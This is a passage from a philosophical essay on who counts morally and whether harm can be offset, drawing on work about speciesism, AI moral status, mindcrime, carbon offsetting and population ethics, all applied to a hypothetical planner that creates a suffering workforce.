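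Savulescu also argues that species membership is arbitrary because it depends on chromosomes or on who can breed with whom. He imagines discovering that half the human population is based on silicon. We probably wouldn't mind much, so he concludes that species was never what mattered. Grau thinks Williams relied instead on the everyday idea of a fellow human being, which is older than genetics and has values built into it, and that we would go on applying this idea to our silicon neighbours. This answers the charge that the concept is biology with no moral content. But it also makes the boundary depend partly on how people already respond to one another. A planner that has never responded to its workers as fellows could describe its own boundary in the same way.

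Some moral theorists imagine an ideal observer who knows everything, favours nobody and takes on the suffering of all beings equally. Williams said that if we took this figure seriously, we would have to imagine it in an unendurable nightmare, wanting to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu both reply that this follows only if the observer cares about suffering and ignores happiness. Grau answers that Williams had all versions of the observer in mind, because any mind at all like ours would be so tormented by the suffering that the added pleasures would be little consolation.

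A planner can write down a hundred entries of -3 without feeling what the workers feel. Grau may well be right about the psychology, and we shouldn't demand that anyone care equally about all suffering, because nobody could. But that limit is a poor reason to leave the entries out of a calculation that somebody is making anyway.

Williams ends with a story in which aliens wiser than us decide that the universe would be better if they removed our prejudices, or removed us. Williams thinks loyalty to our species could justify resisting them. He suspects his critics might end up collaborating, because he doubts they could justify resistance without relying on what they call a prejudice. Singer accepts the consequence. He says that if a fair and well-informed judge really found that removing us was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should side with what is right. Savulescu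 says people could still resist out of self-interest, though Grau points out that this abandons the moral question Williams had asked.

The story is less useful to the planner than it looks. Loyalty explains why humans would defend themselves against a planner whose standard gives them little weight, but it gives the workers the same grounds for resisting. It also doesn't imply that the losing side is unharmed.

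Williams favoured human beings but held that we already have reasons to extend our sympathies to other animals. Grau finds the arguments against factory farming utterly convincing, and says that the moral relevance of being human leaves open when it counts and how much. *Slandering Speciesism* defends speciesism on the related ground that people have taken being human to be sufficient for our moral status, but nobody has thought it necessary. Our sympathy for likeable aliens in films shows this. So even if these workers are not human, they may still count.

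If loyalty halved the weight of a non-human worker, the account would still be negative, at 50 - 150 = -100. The planner needs a weight below one sixth to make the total positive, and nothing in Williams's essay supports a weight that low. Williams also noticed that oppressed human groups eventually speak for themselves, which other animals will never do. Non-human workers who could describe their condition and object to it would resemble the human groups in that respect.

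### The demand for a relevant difference

Another way to argue is to leave open what makes a being count and ask the planner to justify treating two beings differently. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, restate an argument of this kind that they had defended in earlier work:

- If one being deserves some degree of moral consideration and another does not deserve the same degree, there must be a relevant difference between them.
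- There could be AIs that do not differ from human beings in any relevant respect.
- So there could be AIs that deserve a degree of moral consideration similar to that of human beings.

They compare this with familiar arguments against racism, sexism and classism. People who disagree about what grounds moral status can still agree that those grounds, whatever they are, do not differ by race or sex.

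Applied to the workforce, the argument requires the planner to say what separates a worker from a beneficiary. The planner might object that its workers are easily copied, belong to another species or owe the planner their existence. Schwitzgebel and Garza rejected all three objections in their earlier paper. The last is especially weak, because children owe their existence to their parents and do not count for less for that reason.

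The argument is deliberately spare, and this limits what it can do. It doesn't say which differences are relevant, so a planner could accept both premises and maintain that its own workers differ from people in some way that matters. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe two broad families of theory that would settle the question differently. For utilitarians, the capacity for pleasure and suffering makes a being count. Theories based on individual rights look for a higher capacity, such as the ability to choose autonomously or to think of oneself as having long-term interests. (Most of their defenders extend full status to infants and severely disabled people by appeal to potential or to group membership.)

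A planner that could switch between these theories could exclude almost any workforce. It could exclude workers who feel pain on the grounds that they cannot reason about their lives, and workers who reason about their lives on the grounds that they cannot feel pain. A respectable theory supports each exclusion, but no single theory supports both. A planner that is unsure which theory is right has a different problem, which is how much weight to give beings of uncertain status. It can't solve that problem by picking whichever theory counts the fewest victims.

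### Whether a being must be able to feel

Schwitzgebel and Garza assume that only a being that is conscious, or could be, can deserve the consideration we owe to humans. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, deny this. They start from *Political Liberalism*, where the political philosopher John Rawls describes a person as a being with two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, roughly the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, a view of what is worth doing in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires felt experience, so an AI that felt nothing could in principle be a person with claims of its own. They don't think any present system has the two powers, and they think someone would probably have to build them in on purpose.

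It would be easy to add a rule that persons must also be sentient. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar advise against it, because Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens could share while disagreeing about religion and metaphysics, and theories of consciousness are among the things they disagree about. They set out four possible responses to artificial persons:

- Revise Rawls's conception by adding a requirement of sentience.
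- Reject the conception, on the ground that it leads to an unacceptable result.
- Extend personhood to such systems on the same terms as humans.
- Rethink what persons owe one another when some of them are artificial.

They tentatively prefer to rethink rights for artificial persons. Such persons would differ from us in what makes them the same individual over time, what they need to continue existing, and why they cooperate, so giving them the same rights as ours might make little sense.

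An obvious objection is that all this ignores the most important question, whether the system can suffer. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that this gets the priorities backwards. We would think it grossly inadequate to treat human beings merely as sites of pleasure and pain, and a being with our higher capacities would also be due more than that. The reply seems right about what persons are owed. But it doesn't by itself show that a being could have those capacities, in the sense that matters, without any experience, so their case depends mainly on the more detailed claim about the two powers.

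If they are right, the moral account has a gap that no choice of weights can close. Suppose a planner gives an artificial person a full weight of 1 but measures welfare by pleasure and pain. Whatever the planner does to it, the change in welfare is 0, and 1 × 0 = 0. The planner could override all of its plans and record no loss. Under a theory of welfare based on desires, overriding those plans might count as a loss.

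The argument does not justify the opposite exclusion either, in which a planner leaves out sentient workers because they lack a sense of justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar allow that sentience may matter morally, and they treat the two powers as a route to one especially strong kind of standing rather than as a requirement for counting at all.

### Suffering inside an AI's models

Some of the literature on advanced AI describes sources of harm that their owners might never notice. Nick Bostrom suggested the word "mindcrime" for moral harm done by an AI's own thinking, for instance when the computation contains conscious beings who suffer. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) notes that Bostrom's 2014 work on superintelligence, which is mainly about human extinction, also discussed this possibility.

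An AI that needs to predict how people will behave might build models of them, adding more detail to make its predictions more accurate. At some level of detail a model might be conscious, even if it is a poor likeness of the person it represents. The AI may run a great many versions to compare them, and delete each one after use. The number of models isn't limited by the number of people alive, so their suffering could be very large.

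A developer's account would list effects on users and the public, while the AI's models of people would appear only as electricity and computing time. The developer might sincerely intend to count every being that suffers and not know that the machine contained any. This factual error could be unusually hard to correct, because asking the AI to work out what people would conclude about consciousness after long reflection might itself lead it to model people in detail. All of this is speculative, since nobody knows whether such models would be conscious, and an efficient system might predict people well enough without so much detail.

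### Whose wishes an AI should follow

The question of who counts also arises when designers choose an AI's goals. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. It is attractive because designers don't have to write down the right values themselves, but they still have to choose whose wishes the AI will extrapolate. Moret objects in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that the standard proposal includes only humans who exist now. Animals and future digital minds would matter only to the extent that those humans, after reflection, cared about them.

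Moret supports the objection with two invented proposals. One extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive of the laboratory that builds the AI, and the other only the wishes of men. On reflection, the executive, or men, might care equally about everyone else. We would still reject both proposals if we could include all humans, because the people left out would depend on the goodwill of the people included. Moret thinks sentient non-humans are in a worse position than those people, since humans tend to care most about those close and similar to them, and factory farming shows how little protection that leaves for animals.

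In defense of the narrower base, Yudkowsky might say that if we ought to care about animals, people who knew more and thought longer would come to see it, and the AI would act accordingly. Stuart Russell has suggested that human preferences already include the well-being of animals, and that it may be hard to justify building a machine that cares more about animals than people do.

These replies make the proposal different from a plain weight of zero, because the excluded beings get whatever weight the reflective humans would give them, which might be high. But like workers who matter only through the beneficiaries' distress, they would depend entirely on other people's feelings about them. Moret doesn't claim that these reasons for including all sentient beings directly settle what should be done, since practical drawbacks or other considerations might outweigh them.

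### Evidence that exclusion follows interest

People's decisions about which beings to leave out may depend on who benefits, and not only on arguments like these. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, tested this on meat-eaters, most of whom like animals and dislike harming them. They gave participants either dried beef or dried nuts to eat, then asked about their moral concern for animals and about a cow's moral status and mental states. Those who had eaten beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and gave the cow a lower moral status. Eating beef also indirectly reduced how far participants credited the cow with the mental states needed for suffering.

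*Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) followed this up with three studies. In one, 71 Australian psychology students rated 32 animals on ten mental capacities, such as fear, pain and memory, and said whether they would eat each animal. Excluding eight vegetarians, the more mind an animal seemed to have, the less edible people considered it (r = -0.42) and the more wrong they thought it was to eat it (r = 0.80). These correlations fit the idea that people deny minds to the animals they eat, but they fit equally well with the idea that people avoid eating animals they believe have minds.

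An experiment can better separate the two. Bastian and colleagues showed 66 meat-eating students a cow and a sheep. They described one animal as about to move to another paddock to graze, and the other as bound for the abattoir and the supermarket. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the mental capacities of the grazing animal at 4.30 on average and those of the animal bound for slaughter at 4.08. The descriptions gave no information about what the animals could feel, so the difference is hard to explain as a response to evidence. But the difference is small, and the slaughter description always came last, so some of it could be due to order.

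In the remaining study, after researchers asked participants to eat gourmet beef, they credited farm animals with less mind than they had before, and with less than participants who were asked to eat an apple did (summarised in Tan, Bastian and Smillie, 2024, *Who Denies Animal Mind in Response to the Meat Paradox?*). This study comes closest to the planner's situation because the participants were about to benefit.

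Earlier tests of the link between perceived mind and edibility, using other methods, had given mixed results, so Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the first two studies with a much larger sample and a plan registered in advance. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed 959. The correlation between mind and edibility was -0.45, close to the original. Describing an animal as food again lowered ratings of its mind, by 0.30 standard deviations compared with 0.40 in the original. The effect looks real but modest. However, the replication seems to have kept the grazing description first, so it doesn't remove the doubt about order. It also did not include the study in which people expected to eat meat.

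A modest bias can still change the sign of a total that is close to zero. With everyone at full weight, the total here is so negative that slightly understating the workers' pain would not make it positive. If there were only 18 workers, the true total would be 50 - 54 = -4, but a planner who put each worker's welfare at -2.7 instead of -3 would record +1.4.

People can also avoid finding out whether they are hurting someone. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had one participant choose how to divide money with another. In the basic version, the chooser could take $6 and leave the other person $1, or take $5 and leave $5. Only 26% took the $6. In another version, the chooser saw only their own payoffs. The other person's payoffs were either the same as before or swapped, in which case taking the $6 was best for both. The chooser could find out which by clicking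 a free button, but some 44% didn't click. When the payoffs were the same as in the basic version, 63% took the $6.

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of later experiments of this type, found that on average 40% of participants avoided free information about how their choice would affect others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. Some people may skip the information out of haste or inattention, but the results suggest that many who would act decently if they saw a victim's loss will take an easy opportunity not to see it. A planner can do the same by never commissioning a study of the workers' welfare.

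Some philosophers use findings like these to cast doubt on the beliefs themselves. Hopster describes the general form of the argument: if a process unrelated to the truth explains why we have a moral intuition, the intuition does not justify any belief. François Jaquet applies it to speciesism, which he traces to the discomfort of meat-eaters. Hopster finds the approach promising but warns that Jaquet defines speciesism differently from Singer, and that the evidence does not show that meat-eating is the main reason people hold speciesist beliefs. A belief that suits the believer may still be true, so the planner's interest in the workforce cannot prove that the workers count. But because of that interest, the planner's confidence that they do not count is only weak evidence, and someone with nothing to gain should check whether they do.

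### A public account with a border

Governments make the same choice in official figures. The social cost of carbon is the estimated damage, in money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, and US agencies have used it to weigh the benefits of regulations against their costs. The damage occurs all over the world, so an agency must decide whether to count all of it or only the part within the United States.

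The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared the two approaches in a 2020 report, *Social Cost of Carbon*. With future damage discounted at 3% a year, the earlier estimate, which counted global damage, was $50 for a tonne emitted in 2020. The estimate then in use, which counted only domestic damage, was $7. A rule that cost $20 for each tonne it prevented would have passed with the global figure and failed with the domestic one, although the climate forecast was the same.

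There are serious arguments for both the domestic and the global figure. A government answers to its own residents, and long-standing federal guidance directed agencies to focus on effects within the country and report foreign effects separately. But Americans also suffer from emissions elsewhere, and if every country counted only its own damage, each would do too little and all would be worse off. This argument for the global figure doesn't require giving foreigners any weight for their own sake. If an agency reports both figures, readers can at least see how much damage the domestic one leaves out.

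Later policy went further than the domestic figure. In January 2025 a presidential order disbanded the group of agencies that had produced the global estimates, and that May the White House budget office told agencies not to put a monetary value on greenhouse gas emissions unless the law required it. The order criticised the scientific basis of the estimates, which is an objection about facts rather than about whose losses matter. But when an agency leaves out the value, the total is the same as if the damage were zero, for Americans as well as for everyone else.

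## How harm is offset by good done elsewhere

A planner who counts every worker fully records the workforce at -250. It can improve that figure by offsetting, which means doing good elsewhere without changing the workers' lives, their weights or its definition of harm. If it pays for wells that are worth +250 to a village of strangers and enters both acts in one account, the total is zero. Unlike a planner who leaves the workers out, this one admits the loss. But the wells don't depend on the workers' labour, so the planner could have paid for them without creating any workers.

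In *Moral Offsetting*, Foerster (2019) discusses Jeff, who used to avoid meat because producing it harms animals. Jeff calculates that a year of eating meat harms animals about as much as a $200 donation to animal charities would help them. He would rather do both than neither, so each year he now eats meat and donates an extra $200.

- Wrongness offsetting: G offsets the wrongness of B if and only if doing B alone is wrong, but doing both is permissible.
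- Blameworthiness offsetting: G offsets the blameworthiness of B if and only if doing B alone would make someone a morally worse person than doing neither, but doing both would not.

If Jeff offsets the wrongness, he does nothing wrong when he eats meat. If he offsets only the blameworthiness, he still acts wrongly but ends up no worse a person overall.

These definitions cover too many cases, so Foerster adds conditions. The harm condition requires that B still does harm when G accompanies it. Otherwise a parent who drops a child off at soccer practice and later picks her up would be offsetting, because it would be wrong to drop her off and never return. The avoidability condition requires that the agent could do G without B. Suppose a rescuer can reach five people in danger only by stepping on the foot of a man who is blocking the path. Stepping on his foot would be wrong by itself but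 is permissible as part of the rescue, and it isn't offsetting because the rescue can't happen without it. Jeff, by contrast, could give the $200 without eating meat, which is largely why his conduct seems questionable. The motivation condition requires that the agent does G to offset B. Foerster is less sure that this condition is necessary, and includes it mostly because motives affect how much praise or blame someone deserves.

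The workforce and the wells meet all of these conditions. The workers suffer whether or not the village has water, the planner could dig the wells without them, and it digs the wells to balance its moral account.

### Which moral theories allow it

Foerster asks which moral theories could allow a good act to make an otherwise wrong one permissible, without taking a position on which theory is true.

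| Theory | An act is permissible if and only if | Allows wrongness offsetting? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising consequentialism, possibilist | it belongs to the best set of acts the agent could perform | No |
| Maximising consequentialism, actualist | what would happen if the agent did it is at least as good as what would happen otherwise | Yes |
| Satisficing consequentialism, global | the agent's acts over a whole life do enough good together | Yes |
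| Satisficing consequentialism, local | the act does enough good by itself | No |
| Rule consequentialism, compliance | it follows the rules that would do the most good if people complied with them | Arguably not |
| Rule consequentialism, acceptance | it follows the rules that would do the most good if people accepted them | Possibly |
| Kantian ethics | it treats each person as an end, never merely as a means | Arguably not |

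Jeff could avoid meat and also give the $200, which would do more good than what he does now. A possibilist therefore thinks eating meat is wrong whether or not he donates. An actualist considers what Jeff would do if he gave up meat. Jeff would keep the $200, and the result would be no better than now, so the actualist thinks eating meat is permissible.

By the same reasoning, the planner may create the workforce if it would dig the wells only when it also does so, because the total is zero either way. If it would have dug the wells anyway, creating the workforce is wrong, because the total is 0 with the workforce and +250 without it. The planner therefore gets a better verdict if it is less generous. Foerster notes that philosophers sometimes treat results like this as a reason to reject actualism, and this one does seem hard to accept.

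Satisficing theories require people to do enough good rather than as much as possible. If the requirement covers a whole life, a planner with a long record of good works might still meet it after creating a workforce. If it covers each act separately, those works don't affect whether creating the workers does enough good.

The two forms of rule consequentialism differ because people don't follow every rule they accept. A rule requiring Jeff to avoid meat and donate anyway would do more good than one permitting offsets, provided everyone obeyed it. But people might obey the rule permitting offsets more often, so it could do more good in practice. That doesn't make it the best rule, since common-sense morality is also fairly undemanding and arguably doesn't allow offsetting.

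For a Kantian, helping one person doesn't change whether an act treats another merely as a means. Kantians recognise imperfect duties, such as the duty to help others, which leave some choice about when to act. If you must help either Gail or Ben but not both, helping Gail makes it permissible not to help Ben. At most, this allows people to offset failures to help. Kantians regard the duty not to harm others intentionally as perfect, so it applies on every occasion, however much good the planner does elsewhere.

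Foerster thinks a person can offset blameworthiness even if they can't offset wrongness, but that this depends on their motive. On Julia Markovits's account, an act deserves praise to the degree that the agent's reasons for doing it match the reasons that justify it. Jeff's donation is justified because it helps animals. If he gives only to keep his moral record clean, he earns no praise to set against the blame for eating meat. If he wants to avoid leaving the world worse, or cares somewhat about the animals, he earns a little. An exceptionally good act may then earn enough to offset the blame, because even 5% of the praise due for giving a kidney to a stranger is a lot. A planner who digs wells purely to bring its total back to zero would earn very little praise.

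A planner who wants to do good efficiently has a more modest option, which Foerster calls moral triaging. Someone who knows she won't meet all her obligations can start with those that achieve the most for the least effort. Jeff might donate first and give up meat later, if ever. He need not believe that the donation makes eating meat permissible. Likewise, a planner could dig the wells first because they are easier, while still recording the workers' loss as a wrong it has yet to put right.

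### Carbon offsetting

The most familiar kind of offsetting involves greenhouse gases. Someone who takes a flight pays for trees that will absorb as much carbon dioxide as the flight added, or for equipment that will stop other people emitting that much. The philosopher John Broome argued in 2012 that a person who offsets all their emissions does no harm by them, and so no injustice. Warming depends on the total amount of gas in the atmosphere, so it doesn't matter that the trees absorb different molecules from those the aircraft emitted.

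Many readers took the earlier paper to be about carbon, so Foerster wrote a blog post, *Carbon offsetting ≠ moral offsetting* (2019), distinguishing preventing a harm, as carbon offsetting does, from making up for one, as Jeff's donation does. On this view, emissions do harm only by contributing to climate change, so someone who adds nothing overall has not contributed. Foerster compares this to repairing a car's faulty brakes before driving it. Jeff's donation helps other animals but not the ones he eats. If Foerster is right, people who accept carbon offsets can consistently reject the wells, which do nothing to help the workers.

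Baras (2024) argues in *Carbon Offsetting* that emitting and offsetting is not morally equivalent to not emitting. His first objection is that the net result differs. Fossil carbon would otherwise have stayed out of the atmosphere for 100 to 200 million years on average, while trees release most of their carbon within about a century. A wind farm that a customer helps fund might have gone ahead anyway, and loggers who lose access to a protected forest may cut down another. Most offsets also take effect after the emissions, so there is more gas in the atmosphere in the meantime. Baras accepts that buying extra offsets or using better technology could in principle solve these problems, so they are reasons to distrust a claim of net zero but not to reject offsetting as such.

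Baras's second objection is that more than the net result matters. Suppose people are secretly adding a toxin to a reservoir, and others will suffer terribly from drinking the water. You could add some toxin and then take out the same amount, or you could add none. Baras thinks it is significantly better to add none, because adding any involves you in a harmful scheme. He thinks it is worse still to add toxin and then pay another polluter to hold back, since that polluter should have done so anyway.

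The reservoir intuition is plausible, but it concerns the polluter's conduct more than any harm to the drinkers. Baras himself says that someone who takes out as much as they added would not owe the drinkers compensation, though someone who paid another polluter would. Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity similarly argue that removing gas often makes it permissible to impose a risk, while preventing other people's emissions typically does not. *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks* questions their view and proposes different conditions.

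### Worsening a harm and then reducing it

In *Offsetting Harm*, Deigan (2021) doubts that even a perfect carbon offset prevents the harm done by the original emissions. He uses a set of invented cases in which an evil man, B, is about to use a machine to give an innocent person, C, a mildly painful electric shock. The more weight there is on the machine's scale, the more the shock will hurt. The scale has 7 pounds on it, and a bystander, A, can remove a weight only by adding one of his own or paying a large fee.

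If A puts a one-pound weight on the scale because he is tired of carrying it, he makes C's shock worse and acts wrongly. But if he swaps his red one-pound weight for a blue one-pound weight on the scale because he prefers blue, the total stays at 7 pounds, and C seems to have no more complaint than if A had walked past.

Deigan rejects the natural explanation that A has done no harm, because A's red weight is still on the scale, raising the voltage like every other weight. Removing the blue weight did not change that. To prevent his own act from doing harm, A would have had to remove the red weight, just as a man who wants his trigger-pull to be harmless must unload his own gun and not somebody else's.

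Deigan supports this by changing the order. In one case, A takes the blue weight off first, leaving 6 pounds, and then adds the red one. In a second case, the scale held 6 pounds from the start and A adds a weight. Everything from the moment A adds the weight until C feels the shock could be the same in both cases. Adding the weight clearly does harm in the second case, so Deigan concludes that it also does harm in the first.

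The usual exceptions to the rule against harming don't explain why the swap is permissible, because it brings no great benefit and C has not consented. If you value your legs equally, a doctor's own gain doesn't justify amputating the right one to save the left without your permission. Deigan therefore replaces the ban on doing harm with a ban on making a positive net contribution to a harm. A has added one pound and removed one, so his net contribution is zero. It would be positive if he had added two.

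The new rule doesn't allow A to exchange one harm for another. Suppose A stops B from shocking C, then gives C a shock of the same voltage. C is no worse off than if A had stayed away, but A has acted wrongly. A alone caused the shock that C felt, and preventing a different shock doesn't reduce that contribution. Deigan also thinks that A may not make C's pain milder but longer, at least without C's consent.

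Deigan admits that it is hard to explain why it should matter which shock is which when the two feel identical. The usual explanation of the ban on harming appeals to people's control over their own bodies and minds, but C's control seems no greater in one case than in the other. His rule fits our judgements about these cases better than it explains them. One could also dispute his claim that the swap does harm. By the comparative test, adding the red weight makes C worse off, but the whole exchange does not. Deigan's own rule applies to an agent's conduct as a whole, so this dispute may matter less than it seems.

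His rule would allow some practices that look like offsetting. Someone who buys meat and pays another customer not to buy the same amount from the same supplier might make no net contribution to the harm. Jeff's donation would not qualify if it only helps other animals. The wells would not qualify either, because the workers were not already going to suffer when the planner acted. The planner contributed all of their suffering, as A did when he shocked C himself, and did not spare them any other harm.

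### Whether a planner could buy any wrong

Askell (2016), in *Can we offset immorality?*, considers someone who wants a steak and believes that buying it does 10 units of expected harm by encouraging farmers to breed more cattle that will have bad lives. If she also gives $50 to an effective animal charity, she creates 50 units of expected well-being. If only the overall amount of harm and benefit matters, eating the steak and donating is at least as good as doing neither. Askell expects the objection that donating and skipping the steak would be better still.

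Askell offers two replies. First, the objection may rule out more than its supporters want, because it equally forbids being a vegetarian who gives nothing. Second, the best option may be irrelevant if the person wouldn't choose it. Suppose you ought to grade papers tonight but know that if you go to the cinema with friends, you will come home and fall asleep. It seems odd to say that you should go because you could, in principle, do both. This example is persuasive for limits that someone can't easily overcome, but less so for the planner, which has the money for the wells and would withhold it only because there was no harm to a workforce to offset.

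Askell is more troubled that offsetting could justify anything, even torture, for someone who does enough good elsewhere. A person who cares only about total harm can object that offsetting a grave wrong will rarely be the best realistic option, that a society which tolerated it would be terrible, and that becoming someone who does it is likely to lead to worse acts. Askell finds these reasons compelling in practice, but they all depend on facts that could have been different.

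In *Axiology, Morality, Law*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander separates three systems of judgement. Axiology ranks states of the world as better or worse. Morality turns those rankings into rules that people with limited time, knowledge and goodwill can live by together. Law turns some of those rules into ones that police and courts can enforce. Alexander proposes that people can offset axiological harms but not violations of morality. In his view, someone who builds a power plant that emits a million tons of carbon a year, but offsets this by preventing 1.1 million tons of emissions elsewhere, has wronged nobody. Spitting in a stranger's face does far less harm, but the spitter can't make it right by paying to prevent another person from spitting.

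The framework also suggests an answer to the objection about skipping the steak. A person who doesn't choose the best option falls short by the standard of axiology but may not have broken any moral rule. Alexander doesn't claim the barrier is absolute, and he would accept a murder that cured cancer forever. He describes the whole scheme as one possible way of looking at the problem.

For the workers, the difficulty is where the moral rules come from. Alexander counts eating meat among the harms people can offset because humans and animals share no bonds of trust and no accepted rule forbids it. By that reasoning, a planner may offset the suffering of any being its community has never agreed to protect. Many forms of cruelty to slaves once broke no accepted rule, and the slaves' suffering was no less serious for that. Alexander's distinction works well for insults between neighbours, whom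 the rules already protect, but it would give the least protection to beings the community has left out.

### Benefits to one person and harms to another

A more general objection is that the village's water does nothing for the workers. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons. A person can sensibly accept a painful hour at the dentist for years without toothache, because the same person feels the pain and enjoys the benefit. Utilitarians apply the same reasoning to a whole society, in which some people are harmed and others benefit. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick made the related point that there is no larger social being that loses in one part and gains in another, only separate people with their own lives. Sacrificing one of them, he argued, benefits others and gives that person nothing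 in return.

According to this objection, the planner's figure of zero doesn't describe anyone's situation. The workers' lives are at -3, and the clean water goes to the villagers, who are different people. Paying the village cannot compensate the workers, though paying the workers themselves might.

Stefánsson (2022), in *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, makes a similar argument against carbon offsets. If the duty not to harm is a duty of justice, we owe it to each person, and can't fulfil it by harming one and protecting another. Weather is so sensitive to small changes that a flight may cause a storm, and the offset may later prevent a drought somewhere else. Even if the total harm is the same, the storm's victims are different people from those spared the drought. John, Askell and Wilkinson, in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, likewise argue that standard offsets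 don't reverse the original harm or even benefit the group that suffered it.

In *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, Elson (2024) accepts that offsets move harm from some people to others, and reports that Broome no longer holds his 2012 view. Elson argues that this need not be unjust as long as nobody's risk goes up. He imagines teaching a full class when he learns that an air-conditioning unit will explode and injure whoever is sitting below it, but he doesn't know which unit. If the students are playing musical chairs, he does nobody an injustice by letting the game continue for another thirty seconds, even though someone different may be hurt. All the students could reasonably accept this beforehand. This test belongs to a wider tradition of justifying acts to each person affected. We also can't avoid shifting climate harms between people, because even going to the supermarket on a different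 day does so.

His defence depends on equal risks. He concedes that it fails if emissions increase the danger now and offsets reduce it only for people living later. But he doubts that the timing clearly differs once we consider how buying a ticket or an offset affects the market. *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, a reply to Elson, argues that the delay can increase risks and that not emitting is a defensible default.

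Elson's argument doesn't help the planner, whatever the answer for carbon. He says that someone who knew she would be the victim could not reasonably accept the arrangement without a very good reason. The planner doesn't know the workers as individuals before it creates them, but it knows that all of them will live at -3 and none will ever drink from the wells.

A consequentialist can reply that weighing one person's loss against another's gain doesn't require treating them as the same person. Each counts separately, and the weighing is necessary because they are separate. An ambulance driver who speeds to save a patient puts pedestrians at risk for someone else's benefit. Forbidding all such trade-offs would ignore the patient, who is also a distinct person with only one life. The consequentialist need not claim that the pedestrians are compensated, only that the driver has stronger reason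 to speed than not to.

This is a good defence of unavoidable trade-offs, but offsetting, as Foerster defines it, is avoidable. The ambulance has to speed to reach the patient in time, but the wells can supply the village without any workers. The villagers' claim to water therefore gives the planner no reason to create the workforce. A possibilist consequentialist would agree, and would tell the planner to dig the wells without creating the workers. To defend doing both, the planner has to add that it would not dig the wells unless it also created the workers, which is a fact about its own willingness and not about what the villagers need.

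### Who sets the exchange rate

Someone who accepts offsetting still has to decide how much good makes up for a harm. Foerster lists several possible requirements. The good might have to concern the same subject as the harm, so that Jeff could offset eating meat by giving to an animal charity but not to one that fights malaria. Its results might have to be at least as good as those of refraining from the harm. The moral reason for doing it might have to be stronger than the reason against the harm, perhaps two or three times as strong. The good might also have to go beyond what duty requires, since Jeff can't offset eating meat by refraining from murder.

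A planner who sets its own standard makes these choices too. Let G be the good done to strangers, measured in the same units as the workers' losses, and let v be their moral weight. Let k be the number by which the planner multiplies harms that it causes itself. The account of the workforce and the wells together is

A = 50 - 300k + vG

With k and v both at 1, the planner needs to do 250 points of good to bring the account to zero. If it gives the strangers a weight of 5 because they are its favourites, it needs only 50. If it holds instead that causing harm is twice as bad as failing to do good, k is 2 and it needs 550. The amount of good required varies by a factor of eleven, though the workers' lives are the same in every case. On the minimalist theories of value described earlier, no amount of pleasure alone would be enough.

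Which goods may offset which harms can matter as much as these weights. Stefánsson estimates that offsetting an average American's lifetime emissions costs about $6,000 and saves between six months and seven years of life in total, spread over billions of people. The same money given to a malaria charity would be expected to save one or two lives, most of them young children with more than 57 years ahead of them. A planner that may use any good as an offset could therefore fund malaria treatment and pay far less for each year of life saved than one that must offset a harm with the same kind of good. Allowing the planner to create happy beings as offsets would give it still more options.

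Estimates of what a given payment achieves also vary widely. Alexander puts the price of offsetting a year's meat at anywhere from $5 to $500. The low figure relies on a charity evaluator's estimate that he says others dismiss as invented. The high figure is roughly the cost of buying the animals. If the true price is $500, a meat-eater who pays $5 has made up for 1% of the harm. Elson could offset his flight from London to Montreal for £14.61 through a global portfolio of projects or for £59.40 by planting trees in Britain. Baras reports that one airline charged €20 a ton for a reduction ten years away and €770 a ton for an immediate one. Better evidence could narrow these estimates, but it can't determine how heavily the planner should weigh the harms it causes.

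An offset must also be something the planner would not otherwise have done, and outsiders can rarely check this. Suppose the planner has paid for a village's wells every year for a decade. In the year it creates the workforce, it can call the usual payment an offset and report a total of zero, even though the only changes from the year before are the 100 workers living at -3 and the ten people who are better off because of them.

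## How creating new beings is used to balance suffering

A planner that digs wells to offset its workforce's suffering helps villagers who already exist. It could also offset that suffering by creating something new. Suppose it counts everyone fully, so that the workforce alone comes to -250. In the first variant, it also creates 100 happy beings with a welfare of +3 each. In the second, it makes 300,000 things that have no welfare but are worth 0.001 each by its standard. Either addition adds +300 to the planner's moral account.

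| What the planner creates | Workers | Beneficiaries | Planner's total | Total of everyone's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The workforce alone | -300 | +50 | -250 | -250 |
| The workforce and 100 happy beings | -300 | +50 | +50 | +50 |
| The workforce and 300,000 valued things | -300 | +50 | +50 | -250 |

The planner gives the workers full weight here, but they are no better off than when it gave them none, and it gets the same +50.

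### Adding happy lives to the total

On a total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of welfare, whoever has it. The happy beings' 300 counts as much as the workers' 300, so the first variant is better than creating nobody. But the planner could do better still by creating only the happy beings, for a total of +300, because adding the workforce lowers the total by 250. As with the wells, the offset works only if the planner can't or won't do the good part alone. The planner's case is strongest if the happy beings could live only on what the workers produce. A total theorist would then have to approve of the whole scheme.

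A total theorist would also have to approve of much worse schemes. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is that a population of very good lives can be worse than one that combines terrible lives with a huge number of lives barely worth living. For example, a world with 1,000 people at +10 each has a total of 10,000. A world with 1,000 people at -10 and 2.1 million at +0.01 has a total of -10,000 + 21,000 = 11,000, so it is better on a total view. The lives at +0.01 could even contain hours of unbearable agony, with just enough bliss to outweigh it.

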